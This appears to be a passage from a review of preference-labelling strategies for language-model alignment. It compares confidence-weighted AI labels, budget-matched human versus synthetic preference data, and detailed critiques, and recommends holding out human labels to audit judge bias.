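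A labeller's confidence gives some indication of which labels to trust. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, built on Tao and Li's design by giving each label a weight of

2p − 1

where p is the probability the labeller gives its own choice. A label with p = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.9 and one with p = 0.55 gets 0.1. Since 1 − p is the labeller's estimate of its error rate, the weight is the same 1 − 2e as before. It is the best weight for combining labels with random errors, provided the estimates are accurate. With human labels for 20% of HH-RLHF (about 34,000 pairs), this method beat ordinary DPO on all the human labels. Each result comes from a single run and a reward model did the scoring, so the size of the lead is uncertain. A confidently biased labeller would also gain influence under this scheme.

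### Experiments with equal budgets

The cost of labels matters more to a developer than their number. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, November 2026) compared human and AI-generated preference data at the same price. It priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30, based on the reported cost of an earlier project. A synthetic pair, in which language models wrote the conversation and both answers and chose the label, cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

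Judging accounted for nearly all of the cost of the synthetic data, because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. A single vote would have cost about 0.03 cents.

They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, and an LLM judge compared the results with reference answers:

- Up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat every human dataset. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars.
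- More synthetic data could then do harm. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.
- At $13,000, which pays for 10,000 human pairs, the human choices from HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models on helpfulness. Human data never caught up on summaries.
- Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources didn't improve on the better source alone.

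These results are good evidence about which dataset to buy on a small budget, but weaker evidence about the labels themselves. The datasets differed in their answers as well as their judgements, and Banerjee and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers. The human-labelled summaries date from 2020, so better-written synthetic answers may explain part of the lead. Sharma, Keh and colleagues raised much the same objection to AI preference labels. In a cleaner test, people and an AI judge would label pairs from the same set, and the judge would label more of them for the same money.

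The plateau is also specific to this setup, in which one 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic answers. A stronger generator might raise it. The researchers only pooled the two kinds of data, so the failure of mixing isn't evidence against using human feedback to train or guide the labeller. They suggest that small amounts of targeted human data might work better.

All the labels in that study were choices with no further detail. The closest to an equal-budget test of detailed feedback is still the December 2025 study by CH-Wang and colleagues, in which marking passages took only 9% longer than ranking alone. Spending that extra time on about 9% more rankings would have been very unlikely to close a gap of 169 Elo points. The estimate of that gap from human judges was very uncertain, but 2,898 comparisons by an automated judge gave an even larger gap of 253 points (95% interval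 207 to 291).

CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their protocol yields 10.4 training pairs in the time that ranking yields little more than one, though they warn against simply counting pairs. They didn't test quicker versions, such as having annotators mark only the one or two worst passages. The study compares only two ways of using human time and doesn't compare the common recipe with bulk AI labelling.

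In EnGRICH's experiments, RC-GRPO used a fifth of the pairs and roughly matched verdict-only training. If the critiques were entirely responsible, a critique would be worth buying at up to about five times the price of a choice.

None of the studies here compared these three ways of spending the same budget: buying critiques to train a feedback model, buying bare choices to train a labeller, and spending everything on a prompted judge. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) derives how to divide a budget between exact labels and human comparisons of two AI-generated labels, but its theory doesn't cover critiques.

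### When each choice wins

Automated labels are the better choice when a model can check the answer by working through it again, as in mathematics, where labels from strong reasoning models now outperform the human labels in PRM800K. They are also better for general helpfulness when the budget is very small. A few hundred dollars buys too few human choices to train on directly, but enough synthetic pairs to get most of the available improvement. This advantage shrinks as the budget grows, because adding more AI labels eventually stops helping and doesn't remove the errors they share.

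Human choices without detailed feedback are worth buying when the AI judge can't predict what the intended users prefer. Galatolo and Beloucif found signs of this problem in PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. Preferred and rejected answers formed distinct groups in a pretrained model's activations, but the groups were much less distinct after the model's standard post-training. A developer with this problem and fewer than about 1,000 labels should probably train a small labeller on them. With several thousand, training on the labels directly may work better, at least with DPO.

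Detailed human feedback is most likely to be worthwhile when annotators must read long, difficult answers anyway, because marking the details then adds little work. It also makes sense when the reason for a choice is hard to infer from the choice alone, or when judges tend to accept the same kind of mistake. For short answers that people can compare in under a minute, a critique that takes five times as long has to be five times as useful for training, and no experiment shows that critiques are that useful.

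The value of a label also depends on which answers are compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed pairs made by sampling N answers to a prompt and matching the best with one of the others. A larger N widens the gap in quality, which makes each comparison more informative, but it leaves out comparisons between middling answers. They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are cheap. However, their theory is based on the number of labels and ignores reading time, and finding the best of eight long answers takes a person much longer than comparing two.

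Whichever kind of label a developer buys, some of the human budget should go to a random sample that is not used for training. At $1.30 each, 500 human preference labels cost $650. If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time, a developer can use these labels to estimate its average bias to within about four percentage points, which is enough to detect a six-point bias towards longer answers. Detecting a one-point bias would take about 7,700 labels.
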